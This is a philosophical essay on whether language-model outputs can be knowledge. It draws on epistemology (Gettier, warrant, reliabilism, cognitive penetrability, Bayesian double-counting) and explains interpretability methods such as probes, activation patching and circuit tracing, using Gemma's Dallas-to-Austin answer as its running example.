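# Whether the outputs of neural networks can be knowledge, and what inspecting their internal representations adds

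## Knowledge, warrant and the inside of a neural network

Neural networks are computer programs whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers that a training procedure sets, rather than from rules that a programmer writes. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, learn to continue text, and people now ask them questions they would once have taken to a reference book or an expert. Many of the answers are true. Whether they can also be knowledge is a question for epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies what knowledge is and what makes a belief reasonable. The question has recently become partly experimental because researchers can read and alter much of what happens inside a network as it produces an answer.

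Gemma-3-4B-it is a small language model from Google that anyone can download. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) found that the model continues the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" at a probability of 92 per cent. Does the model know that Austin is the capital? And may a person believe it with the model's output as their only source?

These are separate questions, and a "no" to the first leaves the second open. A thermometer knows nothing, yet a parent can learn from one that a child has a fever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perceptual Experience and Perceptual Justification* (2015) points out that the parent needs some reason to believe that the thermometer works. The reverse is also possible. A witness may know exactly what happened, but a jury that has caught her in two lies is not justified in believing her.

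### What knowledge adds to true belief

Most epistemologists hold that a person can know something only if it is true and they believe it. True belief is not enough, however. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), William flips a coin and is confident, on no basis, that it will land tails. It does, so his belief was true, but he did not know it would. The traditional remedy is to add a third condition, that the belief be justified.

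"Know" also has a weaker sense. A teacher who wonders how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria may count the ones who write "Vienna", and by that standard Gemma does well on Dallas. Most philosophers who accept this weak sense also grant that there is a stronger one, and that the argument is about the stronger one. Some philosophers also dispute that knowledge requires belief. Colin Radford described a man who thinks he is guessing in a history quiz but gets most of the answers right, because he once learned them and never forgot. Radford concluded that the man knows the date of Queen Elizabeth's death without believing it. Others reply that he tacitly believes it, or that he does not know it.

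Edmund Gettier argued in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) that a belief can be true and justified without being knowledge. In one of his cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and, without knowing it, he also has ten coins in his own pocket. His belief is true and he has good evidence for it, but Gettier argued that it isn't knowledge, since Smith inferred it from a false belief about Jones and it is true only by luck. Philosophers have proposed many repairs to the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* finds no consensus that any of them succeeds.

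The Dallas question allows a cruder version. Someone who thinks that Dallas is in Oklahoma and that Austin is the capital of Oklahoma will also say "Austin". A correct answer can rest on falsehoods, and the answer alone does not show whether it does.

If Smith's belief is justified and true but not knowledge, then knowledge requires more than justification and truth. Alvin Plantinga uses "warrant" to mean whatever, in sufficient amount, turns a true belief into knowledge. On this usage, Smith has justification but lacks warrant. Tyler Burge instead divides warrant into justification, which consists of reasons the person can access, and entitlement, which a person can have without being able to access or even understand what confers it. A belief can be warranted in Burge's sense and still be false. Others use the terms loosely. PhilPapers' *The Gettier Problem*, for example, describes the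 traditional analysis of knowledge as "justified (or warranted) true belief".

Plantinga's usage fits the two questions about Gemma better, since both concern knowledge. Warrant is what the model's true beliefs, if it has any, would need in order to be knowledge. For the person relying on an output, warrant is what grounds that reliance well enough to yield knowledge. Justification is weaker, since it only makes a belief reasonable to hold, and a justified belief can be false or, like Smith's, true by luck.

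Epistemologists also disagree about what justification depends on. Internalists say that it depends only on what the believer can access. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* cites Laurence BonJour for a similar view of knowledge, that it requires the thinker to have good enough reasons available on reflection. Externalists say that justification can also depend on facts the believer can't access. Process reliabilists, the best-known externalists, hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs.

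Gemma can illustrate the difference. Zahedi and colleagues gave it 46 questions like the Dallas one about cities in the United States, and it answered 25 correctly. It often stopped at the state, answering "Florida" when the question was about Tampa. A reader who has never seen that figure, and who has found the model right every time she checked, has good reasons, as far as she can tell, to believe "Austin". For a reliabilist, the model's error rate may count against her belief even if she never learns of it. Both views have problems. Externalism can explain why justified beliefs tend to be true, as Vahid notes in *Internalism and externalism in epistemology* (2017), but it has difficulty with the victim of a deceiving demon, whose experiences are just like anyone else's and whose false beliefs seem just as justified.

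If the reader does hear of the figure, it takes away much of the support that the model's output gave to "Austin", but it gives her no reason to think that the capital is some other city. Philosophers, following John Pollock, call such information an undercutting defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as an atlas that marks Houston as the capital. Pollock's example of undercutting was an object that looks red. Learning that a red light is shining on it undercuts the belief that it is red, though it may still be red. Undercutters are typically facts about how a source works, so a network's developers and critics might find some by looking inside it.

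### How a network gets from question to answer

Gemma splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with a list of 2,560 numbers. The lists then go through 34 layers. In each layer an attention step moves information between tokens, so that the list for "is" can take something up from the list for "Dallas". A second step, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each token's list by itself. In its textbook form it multiplies the numbers by fixed coefficients and adds them up, passes the sums through a simple function (a common one turns negative numbers into zero), then multiplies and adds again. The layer adds the results of both steps to the list it received. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this as

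h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_ℓ stands for the lists after layer ℓ and h′_ℓ for the lists after that layer's attention step alone. (The formula leaves out some rescaling.) At the top, the model turns the last token's list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and "Austin" comes first.

A network's weights are the coefficients that stay fixed after training. Gemma-3-4B has around four billion of them. The activations are the numbers that a layer computes for a given input, so they change with every prompt.

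Training sets the weights, which start out random. The procedure runs the network on a stretch of text, compares the probabilities it gives for the next token with the token that follows, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text, and further training on instructions and answers turns the network into an assistant. Nobody enters the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas. Barez and colleagues observe that people specify how models learn but not what they learn, so even the company that built a network has to do research to find out what it has learned.

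### What inspection measures

For the Dallas prompt, the lists after all 34 layers contain 87,040 numbers per token. Anyone who has the weights can print these numbers, but it is harder to say what they stand for, if anything. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend a distinction that philosophers of mind have long used, between the vehicle of a representation (a pattern of activations, say) and its content (the state of Texas). On their account, a pattern represents Texas only if its function is to carry information about Texas and so help drive the right behaviour. A representation can also be wrong, as when the pattern for Texas occurs in answer to a question about Tulsa. Merely tending to occur when Texas is the topic is not enough to make a pattern a representation of Texas, and methods of inspection differ in how much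 more than this correlation they can show.

The simplest method is a probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some property from activations. For example, if a layer produced two numbers per statement instead of 2,560, a probe might multiply the first by 1 and the second by −1, then add the results. The probe's direction would be (1, −1), and it would label a statement "true" when the sum was above 0.

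| Statement | Activation | Score | Probe's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| First true statement | (2, 1) | 2 − 1 = 1 | true |
| Second true statement | (3, 0) | 3 − 0 = 3 | true |
| First false statement | (−1, 2) | −1 − 2 = −3 | false |
| Second false statement | (0, 3) | 0 − 3 = −3 | false |

The probe gets all four right, so (1, −1) is a candidate for a truth direction, a direction in activation space along which true and false statements separate. A real probe learns its coefficients from many labelled examples, and the researcher then tests it on statements it was not fitted to. High accuracy on those statements means the property can be decoded from the activations.

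This does not mean that the network decodes it. Suppose the next layer of the toy network only adds the two numbers together. The sums are 3, 3, 1 and 3, so the second false statement now has the same value as the true ones. The probe still scores four out of four, but it relies on a difference that the rest of the network does not use. Barez and colleagues warn that activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses.

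Finding out whether the network uses the information takes an intervention, a change to the activations in mid-computation, after which the researcher looks at what happens to the output. One kind deletes the probe's direction. From each activation h it subtracts the part that lies along the direction w:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

Deleting the component along w = (1, −1) moves the points (2, 1), (3, 0) and (0, 3) to (1.5, 1.5), and (−1, 2) to (0.5, 0.5), so every probe score becomes zero. If the deletion makes a network worse at telling true statements from false ones, its performance depended on something in that component. The toy network's outputs don't change, because the coordinates still sum to 3 for the first three points and 1 for the last. A null result in a real network is harder to interpret, since a second copy of the information may be stored elsewhere.

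Another kind of intervention, activation patching, replaces activations with those from a different prompt and measures how much the output changes. Zahedi and colleagues used this and a more selective edit on the Dallas prompt, after first reading the activations with a lens, a tool that translates a token's activations at any layer into the words they favour. "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens ranks it highly at the token "Dallas" from layer 6 onwards, and ranks it first at the final token by layer 25, shortly before "Austin" replaces it. In the selective edit, the researchers replaced the activation's component along the direction for "Texas" with one for "California". At "Dallas", in layer 21, this changed the answer to "Sacramento", with a probability of 89 per cent. Over 40 pairs of US cities, the same edit produced the new state's capital 92 per cent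 of the time, and edits in random directions never did. At the final token, it produced the new capital in at most 8 per cent of pairs, and on the Dallas prompt it only made the model output "California". The edits therefore showed what the lens could not, that the model works out the capital from the state represented at "Dallas" rather than at the final token.

A probe can detect only what the researcher thought to look for, and examining single units is difficult because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Sparse dictionaries are meant to address both problems. The usual tool, a sparse autoencoder, learns many directions, called features, and describes each activation as a mixture of a few of them, h ≈ Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z holds their strengths, nearly all of them zero. Its training penalises both the error in the approximation and the sum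 of the strengths. Researchers then read the passages of text on which a feature is active and give it a label such as "Texas". The method itself measures how well a few directions can reproduce the activations. The label is a human interpretation, and finding out whether the network uses the feature still requires an intervention.

A circuit is a proposed account of how a model's parts work together to produce one behaviour. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the Dallas prompt through Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. It used the method of *Circuit Tracing*, which replaces parts of the model with a more readable component trained to imitate them, then follows how features influence one another in this substitute. Features for Dallas promoted features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote features that favour the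 output "Austin". A shortcut that bypasses the state seemed to operate alongside. Because the resulting diagram describes the substitute, the team tested it on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and left those for naming a capital largely unchanged. Replacing Texas with California inside the model produced "Sacramento", as it later did in Gemma.

Other work suggests that the two-step route is common. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes an automated pipeline that recovered the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 such questions. Suppressing that step lowered the probability of the correct answer. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, editing a group of features that *ADAG* (2026) labels as related to capital cities made the model answer with the intermediate state, "Texas", with a probability of 93.4 per cent.

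A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if disabling it impairs the behaviour, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour when the rest of the network carries activations from an altered input. In practice, small circuits seldom pass both tests. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit usually explains 60 to 80 per cent of the behaviour's variance.

### Why this changes an old problem

People cannot observe most of each other's mental representations, or many of their own. Gettier could stipulate that Smith reasoned through a false belief about Jones because he invented Smith. An investigator studying a real Smith would have to rely on what he says and does, and perhaps on coarse measurements of his brain. Barez and colleagues remark that a network's internal states, unlike a brain's, are readily available to observe and alter. Zahedi and colleagues' tool runs the Dallas prompt on a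 laptop in a few seconds. So a person who relies on a network's output may be able to examine how the network produced it, in far more detail than people have ever been able to examine a human expert's reasoning. This also gives internalists and externalists a new point to debate, because believers may be able to learn facts about a source's inner workings that externalists count as relevant to warrant but that ordinary believers have been unable to access.

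How much people can learn from inspecting a network depends on whether they can interpret its activations as well as read them. Lindsey and colleagues, with full access to Claude 3.5 Haiku and a dictionary of 30 million features, estimated that their diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Some of what a network represents may not match any concept that people have a word for. And when a company does not release a model's weights, outside users see its answers but not the activations that produced them.

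## Whether knowledge survives when the knower shapes every output

When Zahedi and colleagues edited Gemma's activations, its answer about Dallas followed the state represented inside the model, whatever the map of the United States looked like. Someone could generalise from this to an argument that a network never knows anything about the world:

1. A model's own representations fix every output it produces.
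2. So every output reflects those representations.
3. So no output can be knowledge of the world.

The starting premise is nearly true. A prompt can affect the output only through the activations it causes, and the last layer's activations determine the probabilities for the next token. Chatbots usually pick the token partly at random, but that does little to support the claim that their outputs can be knowledge. People are in much the same position, since they see trees only through their own eyes and brains. If the argument works against networks, it works against human knowledge too. Some philosophers have accepted conclusions like that, so the comparison doesn't refute the argument, but the argument's last step is mistaken.

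### The worst argument in the world

In 1985 the Australian philosopher David Stove ran a competition to find the worst argument in the world. According to Franklin (2002), in *Stove's Discovery of the Worst Argument in the World*, half the marks were for how bad the argument was and half for how widely philosophers had endorsed it. Stove awarded the prize to his own entry, the argument that we can know things only as they are related to us, or only under our own forms of perception, or only insofar as they fall under our conceptual schemes, so we cannot know them as they are in themselves.

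Stove parodied the argument by claiming that we cannot eat oysters as they are in themselves, because we can eat them only under the physiological and chemical conditions that make eating possible. Franklin quotes Alan Olding's shorter version, "We have eyes, therefore we cannot see."

Stove found his favourite specimen, which he called "the Gem", in the eighteenth-century idealist George Berkeley. Berkeley argued that nobody can conceive of a tree that exists outside every mind, because anyone who tries has the tree in mind. Two formulas from the philosopher James Van Cleve help to show what goes wrong. Let Cx mean "I conceive of x". Then

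∃x(Cx & ¬Cx)

is the statement that there is something I both conceive of and do not conceive of, which is a contradiction. But

C(∃x¬Cx)

means only that I conceive that there is something I do not conceive of, and there is nothing contradictory in that. A person who supposes that Siberia contains trees nobody has ever thought about has not thereby thought about any one of them. Berkeley still has defenders. *The Worst Argument in the World* (2017), which quotes both formulas, argues that his reasoning is only about the third or fourth worst.

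In *The Loss of the Great Outdoors*, Lovat (2017) quotes Alan Musgrave's general form of the Gem: you cannot do something to things unless a necessary condition for doing it holds, so you cannot do it to things as they are in themselves. The argument about networks fits this pattern: a model cannot answer a question about Texas without representing Texas, so it cannot answer a question about Texas as it is.

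Franklin thinks the invalidity is obvious, since a premise about how we know things does not imply that we fail to know them. In the network version, the slip is in the word "reflects". It could mean that an output depends on the model's representations, or that it depends on them and on nothing beyond them. Suppose that the facts F influence the representations R, which in turn fix the output O. Then anyone who already knew R would learn nothing more about O by learning F:

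P(O | R, F) = P(O | R)

That much follows from the premise, but the conclusion also requires that P(O | F) = P(O), which means that the facts make no difference to the output. If the representations match the facts in 90 per cent of cases, and the output always follows the representations, the output also matches the facts in 90 per cent of cases. The premise does imply that the output cannot carry more information about the facts than the representations do.

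### A calculator that gets the right answer

Franklin's own example is an electronic calculator. Someone presses 2 + 2 and the display shows 4. The wiring causally explains this result, but a full explanation also has to mention that 2 + 2 is 4, because engineers set up the wiring to follow the laws of arithmetic. If the calculator gives a wrong answer, a causal explanation alone, such as a broken connection, is enough.

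He meant this as a reply to sociologists of science such as David Bloor, who held that social causes explain which theories scientists accept, and that explaining something by causes rules out explaining it by reasons. The reply also works against the remark that a language model "only" multiplies and adds numbers, which is true, but also true of a calculator.

The comparison is looser for a network, though, because the engineers who wired the calculator knew arithmetic and built it in, whereas Gemma learned its state capitals from text. People mostly write that Austin is the capital of Texas because it is, so the fact explains the text, which explains the weights and, through them, the answer. If Texas had chosen Houston as its capital, the text would have been different, and presumably so would the answer. That is enough to make the fact part of the explanation, as arithmetic is for the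 calculator.

But training favours whatever people write. If most people repeat a mistake, a network that repeats it is doing what its training selected for, without any broken connection. The network's link to the facts also ends when training ends. If Texas moved its capital next year, a copy of Gemma with the same weights would still answer "Austin". A calculator doesn't have this problem, because arithmetic doesn't change.

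### From representations to the world

Although the argument is invalid, a particular system's representations may still fail to match the world. Franklin grants this. He thinks there is a real problem about how we manage to see, given that we have eyes, and objects only to immediately inferring that we can't.

He also thinks the ancient sceptics had a better argument than the Gem. They argued that nothing distinguishes true appearances from false ones. An experience produced by a deceiving demon could be exactly like one produced by a tree, so the experience gives no reason to favour the tree. The sceptics were asking for a reason to prefer one explanation to another, not inferring that we are cut off from things because we perceive them in our own way. A person reading Gemma's answers faces a small version of the problem. If the model had answered "Houston", the word would have looked just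 as authoritative on the screen. Unlike someone who doubts all experience, though, she can check the answer in an atlas.

Franklin sorts attempts to get from representations to the world into three kinds. Some philosophers, among them Wittgenstein and Stove himself, deny that we are confined to our representations. They hold that we are in direct contact with the world, much as a thermostat is, and that any further account of this contact belongs to science. Franklin is not satisfied, because what we experience depends on what is inside the head. He adds that the problem arises "whether the head is human or robotic".

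At the other extreme, some philosophers thought that only God could close the gap. Descartes appealed to God directly, and the scholastics to a power of insight that God had implanted. Franklin takes a modern example from Richard Taylor, in which a train passenger sees stones on a hillside that spell out a welcome to Wales. If she believes that a natural process put them there, she cannot also treat them as a reason to think she is entering Wales. Taylor suggested that, likewise, someone who thinks the senses arose by a natural process cannot treat what they deliver as evidence about anything else. Franklin replies that few people now want to believe this conclusion, and that since we just open our eyes and see, seeing seems to require a nervous system rather than God.

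Taylor's choice between a sign-writer and a natural process seems too narrow. If stones shifted without anyone arranging them until they matched the name of the place they were in, a passenger who knew this could reasonably rely on them. Training resembles this process, except that it matches text. Franklin points out that defending the senses by appeal to evolution is circular, because the evidence for evolution comes through the senses. Defending a network by appeal to its training need not be circular, because people can study the training and check the answers without using the network.

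The remaining option is to infer the external world as the best explanation of our experience, as physicists inferred atoms from the jittering of particles in a fluid. Franklin calls this the more moderate plan, but complains that philosophers understand such inferences too poorly to say exactly why Berkeley's explanation of experience is worse than the ordinary one. It is easier to test rival explanations against each other with a network. Replacing "Texas" with "California" in the middle of Gemma's computation produced "Sacramento", which should not have happened if Gemma had merely memorised a sentence about Dallas and Austin.

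### Kant and Davidson

Immanuel Kant held that the mind's own structure gives experience its form, and that we know appearances rather than things in themselves. Lovat reports that Stove and Musgrave both thought he relied on the kind of argument made about oysters, but Franklin disagrees. Stove did find a few small Gems in Kant, but Franklin thinks Kant's case rests on the antinomies (pairs of seemingly good proofs with contradictory conclusions), on arguments about what must be true for experience to be possible, and on what people have to do to construct geometric figures or to count. Whether or not those arguments succeed, none of them has the form of the argument about oysters.

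Lovat defends Kant in another way, against Quentin Meillassoux, who holds that Kant deprived philosophy of its "great outdoors", the world as it is whether or not anyone exists to think about it. Lovat argues that Meillassoux relies on a Gem himself when he claims that we can't think of a thing in itself because we would then be thinking of it. Lovat follows Henry Allison in reading Kant's distinction as one between things considered as we can know them and the same things considered apart from the conditions of knowing them. On this reading, Kant's restriction takes away much less than Meillassoux fears. Similarly, a network produces answers about Texas only through its representations of Texas, and this doesn't settle whether those answers are right.

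Stove's list of premises also mentioned conceptual schemes, which raise a different worry. A network might sort the world in a way that no human shares, and its outputs would then be true only relative to its own scheme. Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that this kind of relativism makes no sense, because it needs both a scheme and uninterpreted content, and nobody can explain how the two are related.

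If the scheme is meant to organise the content, Davidson replies that only something with parts can be organised. You can organise a closet by arranging the shoes and shirts in it, but an instruction to organise the closet itself without touching them would be bewildering. And if the parts are experiences such as losing a button or hearing an oboe, a language that organises them already picks out much the same things as ours. If the scheme is instead meant to fit the content, then a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply a true theory, so an alternative scheme would have to be a language that is largely true but that we cannot translate. Davidson doubts that we understand this idea either. The best account of truth he knows is Alfred Tarski's, which requires a statement for every sentence of a language, on the model of "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white". To give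 that statement for a foreign sentence, we have to translate the sentence.

That leaves languages we can translate only in part. In Davidson's example, a ketch sails past and your companion admires the "yawl". He may have mistaken one kind of boat for the other, or he may use the word differently. To decide, you have to assume he is right about most other things. Davidson concludes that differences make sense only against a large background of agreement. He also concludes that dropping the dualism of scheme and content puts us back in "unmediated touch" with familiar objects.

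This partly answers the worry about networks. A model that outputs "Austin is the capital of Texas" has produced an English sentence, and there is no reason to call that sentence true only for the model. If some features inside the network match no human concept, that is a local failure of translation, which Davidson thinks we can make sense of. But his method starts from speakers who hold sentences true, and it doesn't settle whether a language model is one. His position is also close to the view that we were never shut in, so Franklin's complaint about the inside of the head applies to it. Some defenders of conceptual schemes reply that Davidson attacked only a roughly Kantian version of the idea.

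### Expectations that spoil the evidence

The knower's contribution can still do harm. Siegel (2011), in *Cognitive Penetrability and Perceptual Justification*, describes Jill, who believes without good reason that Jack is angry with her. When she sees him, the belief makes his face look angry to her. She then takes this look as further evidence that he is angry. A radiologist's background also changes what she sees, but for the better. If an X-ray looks different to her than it does to a beginner, she can get more information from it, such as whether there is a tumour.

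Siegel calls visual experience cognitively penetrable if the laws of nature allow two people (or one person at different times) to see and attend to the same thing under the same conditions, yet have experiences with different contents because of a difference in their beliefs, moods, desires or other mental states. This narrow definition excludes cases where experiences differ only because people attend to different things. An expert on moths may find them on bark where a beginner sees none, because her eyes settle on moth-shaped patches. This doesn't count, since a beginner who looked at the same patches would see what she sees.

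Jill's reasoning is circular. Siegel compares it to gossip in which Jill tells Jack a rumour, he forgets where he heard it, and he soon repeats it to her. She would be silly to treat his report as much confirmation. Similarly, Jill thinks she is checking her belief against Jack's face when she is really checking it against itself.

Siegel's main target is dogmatism, the theory that if something looks to you to be so, and you have no defeater, the experience is enough by itself to justify believing it. James Pryor, who defends the theory, argued that what an experience justifies is independent of how the person came to have it. Dogmatism then seems to imply that Jill becomes justified by seeing a look that her own belief produced, even though she ought to have suspended judgement before she met Jack, and Siegel finds this implausible.

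A dogmatist could answer that Jill has a defeater, because she could notice that she is seeing just what she expected. But she might have forgotten that she held the belief, and a vain performer who sees approval on every neutral face may not know that he is vain. The dogmatist also can't require everyone to double-check whatever they expected to see, because a visitor who expects a classroom to contain chairs, and sees chairs, surely doesn't need further evidence.

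Other defenders of dogmatism and related views think Jill is justified. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Penetrability of Perception and Epistemic Justification* describes an example from Michael Huemer. You open the fridge and see a box of eggs and a gun. Your state of mind has produced the appearance of the gun, but you have no way to tell. Huemer argues that it would be irrational to believe the eggs are there but not the gun when you could give no reason for treating them differently. Some internalists add that people in Jill's position are justified but lack warrant. Like Gettier's Smith, Jill would then have justification without knowledge.

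Peter Markie tested this suggestion with two gold prospectors, an expert and a beginner who is desperate to find gold. If a demon deceived both of them about everything, neither would have warrant for believing that the nugget in the pan is gold. Yet the beginner, who sees gold because he wants to, would still seem worse off than the expert, so there may be more wrong with him than a lack of warrant. Chris Tucker answers that the beginner is to blame for his experience, and that someone can be both blameworthy and justified.

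Reliabilists have a simpler account. Jack Lyons holds that the influence of other mental states on perception is bad when it makes a person less sensitive to their surroundings and good when it makes them more sensitive. Outside the demon's world, the expert's training makes him better at telling gold from other yellow rocks, and the beginner's craving makes him worse. The influence doesn't have to be rational. If an unfounded fear of snakes makes a walker better at spotting them, Lyons counts that influence as good. Tucker objects that a person's perception can be reliable by luck. If someone sees whatever they want to see, and what they want happens to be true most of the time, a reliabilist may have to call their beliefs justified, which seems wrong.

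Perhaps people don't see this way at all. In *The Rationality of Perception*, a review of the book in which Siegel later developed these ideas, Stokes points out that an anxious speaker may see faces as everyone else does and merely judge them to be hostile. Since researchers have not settled how much beliefs and moods affect human vision, he doubts that anyone can yet use Siegel's theory to work out what they ought to believe. This is a fair objection to a theory of human perception, but it matters less to someone who relies on another person's report or a network's output. If Jill tells you that Jack is angry but would have said so however he looked, her report is poor evidence whether her belief distorted what she saw or only what she concluded from it.

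### Counting the same thing twice

Many researchers describe perception as a roughly Bayesian inference that combines expectations with sensory input. On such a theory, expectations shape everything anybody sees, which makes Jill look less unusual. Siegel (2018), a summary and defence of the book *The Rationality of Perception*, replies to one of these theorists, Andy Clark. Clark thinks it is normally fine for a belief to shape an experience that then strengthens the belief, as long as the whole system stays open to correction. Someone who expects a certain animal may see it in the fog when a different one is there, but the mistake lasts only until the animal makes a noise. Clark's clearest case of perception going wrong is ongoing psychosis, in which new information no longer gets through.

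Siegel answers that a person can be open to correction and still reason badly. If someone concluded that everyone left a party at midnight for fear of getting sunburnt by the snacks, the inference would be bad even if she dropped it at the first objection. Siegel also points out that fog is a good reason to rely on expectations, because it makes the sensory input less precise. But there is no fog between Jill and Jack, so if Jill's visual system still discounts how his face looks, it gives the input too little weight by the Bayesian's own standards.

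Siegel thinks Bayesian perception can avoid being circular. It goes wrong if the system uses a sensory input to revise its expectations, produces an experience from the same input, and then revises the expectations again in response to the experience. Following Jonna Vance, she calls this double-counting the input, and she describes ways to avoid it, such as having the system combine the experience with the expectations it had before the input arrived.

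A person who relies on a network can make a similar mistake with the expectations themselves, which Bayesians call the prior. Bayes's rule is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. In a hypothetical clinic, four out of five patients sent for a chest X-ray have pneumonia, so the prior odds are 4:1. One patient's X-ray has a shadow that is three times as likely with pneumonia as without it, so the likelihood ratio is 3. A network trained on the clinic's records combines the prior odds with the likelihood ratio and outputs odds of 12:1.

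This is the right answer, and the network's prior helped produce it. Suppose the doctor also knows the clinic's figures. She starts from 4:1, multiplies by the network's 12:1 as if it were new evidence, and gets 48:1. She has counted the prior twice, once in her own starting odds and once in the network's answer.

| What goes into the calculation | Odds of pneumonia | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Prior only | 4:1 | 80% |
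| Prior once, X-ray once | 4 × 3 = 12:1 | 92% |
| Prior once, X-ray twice | 4 × 3 × 3 = 36:1 | 97% |
| Prior twice, X-ray once | 4 × 4 × 3 = 48:1 | 98% |

The network's 12:1 is not an error, and the doctor could adopt it or divide it by 4 to recover the 3:1 ratio that came from the X-ray. Dividing is useful when the network's prior doesn't suit the patient. If this patient belongs to a group in which only one in five has pneumonia, the correct odds are 1:4 multiplied by 3, which is 3:4, or a probability of 43 per cent. A network with the clinic's prior built in would still output 12:1. To correct for this, the doctor has to know that the output includes the prior and roughly how large the prior is.

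A broken network that outputs "pneumonia" for every X-ray is just as likely to give that output when the patient is healthy as when the patient is ill, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the doctor's odds should stay at 4:1. Yet at this clinic the network would be right about 80 per cent of patients. This illustrates Tucker's objection that a process can be right most of the time without responding to the case in front of it. Siegel has a version of Jill's story with the same structure. Jack leaves Jill an angry note, which gives her a good reason to believe he is angry, but the belief makes her see anger whether his expression is angry or neutral. The note justifies her belief, and looking at his face should add no further justification.

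### When a model sees what it expects

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, ran an experiment that closely resembles Siegel's story. They took pictures of familiar things and changed a detail that people rarely see changed, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the three-striped Adidas logo or an extra leg to an animal. They then asked five leading models of the time, which accept images as well as text, to count the stripes or legs. The pictures came from seven domains, which also included chess boards and optical illusions.

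The models counted perfectly on the unaltered pictures of familiar subjects. They were right about 17 per cent of the time on average on the altered ones, where about 76 per cent of the time they gave the answer that would have been right for the familiar version. Telling them to double-check, or to rely only on the image, raised their accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

These averages allow a rough estimate of how strong the answers are as evidence. The models gave the familiar answer for all of the ordinary pictures and for about 76 per cent of the altered ones, so the likelihood ratio for that answer is 100 divided by 76, or about 1.3. A person who wants to know whether a particular logo has been altered should therefore hardly change her mind when such a model gives the familiar answer, "three". But an answer of "four" gives her good reason to look again, because the models expect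 the familiar number and almost never gave a different one for an ordinary picture.

The models must have recognised the logo, because they answered with the number of stripes it usually has. The counts alone are not enough to tell why they missed the extra stripe. A model may never have represented it, or may have represented four stripes and then answered from what it had learned about the brand. This is Stokes's question about the anxious speaker, and with a network researchers can investigate it by reading the activations and intervening on them. Newer models have since replaced the five in the study, and the figures should not be applied to them without a new test.

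### Whether the output varies with the facts

A calculator whose display is stuck at 4 gives the right answer to 2 + 2. Entering 2 + 3 would expose the fault, though the answer to 2 + 2 itself could not have been different. The harmless cases differ from the harmful ones in that the output would have been different if the facts in question had been. The working calculator, the radiologist and the clinic's network all meet this condition. Jill does not, because Jack would have looked angry to her even if he had been calm.

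A person can run this test on a fact in front of the model, such as the number of stripes in a picture, by changing the picture. The test is harder to run on facts that the model stored in training, because nobody can change the capital of Texas to see whether the answer changes. The nearest substitute is to vary the question. Gemma was right about just over half of the cities in its test. A stuck display would not have produced that score, but the score also means that Gemma's answers follow the facts only loosely.

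For an output to be knowledge, it has to follow the network's representations, and those have to follow the facts. Edits like those by Zahedi and colleagues can show that an answer depends on a representation, but not that the representation is correct.

Outputs also have to vary with the facts in the right direction. A thermometer whose reading falls when the temperature rises varies perfectly with the facts, but it misleads anyone who doesn't know that it runs backwards. A system can also pass on one range of cases and fail on another. The models in the stripe experiment could tell an Adidas logo from a dog, so their answers varied with the picture, but not with the detail that the question was about.

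An internalist such as Huemer could accept all of this and still hold that a person who cannot tell a stuck system from a working one is justified in believing the output of either. But internalists who say that Jill has justification without warrant should say the same about someone who believes that a logo has three stripes because a model said "three", when the model would have said "three" however many stripes there were. That person does not know how many stripes the logo has, even if the belief is reasonable and correct.

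## Philosophical accounts of cognitive structure applied to neural networks

A printed list of the fifty states and their capitals matches the facts better than the language model Gemma does, but nobody would say that the list knows geography. One explanation is that a knower needs the right kind of internal organisation. Immanuel Kant thought that a mind has to bring certain forms and concepts to what it senses. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thoughts have reusable parts, as sentences do. Martin Davies held that a person who knows a rule without being able to state it must have a single internal cause for all the judgements that the rule covers. Each account implies a kind of internal structure that researchers can look for in a language model.

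### Kant's categories as an architecture

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant asked what a mind must do to have experience. He held that space and time are the forms in which we perceive things, and that a small set of basic concepts, the categories, including substance and cause, applies to everything we can experience. On his view, we could not have learned the concept of a cause by watching events, because we already need it to experience sensations as events in a single world.

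Evans (2022), in *The Apperception Engine*, reads the first half of Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* as the design of a cognitive system that a programmer could build. The system starts from intuitions, Kant's term for representations of one particular object or of one of its attributes at a particular time, such as the dirtiness of a certain jumper. To turn intuitions into experience, the system has to connect them by two-place relations until they satisfy a set of unity conditions. Evans derives Kant's categories from these relations. Roughly, a system that can represent this dirtiness as belonging to this jumper can also class the jumper as something that has attributes, which is close to the category of substance. The resulting experience should be of a world of persisting objects whose attributes change according to general laws.

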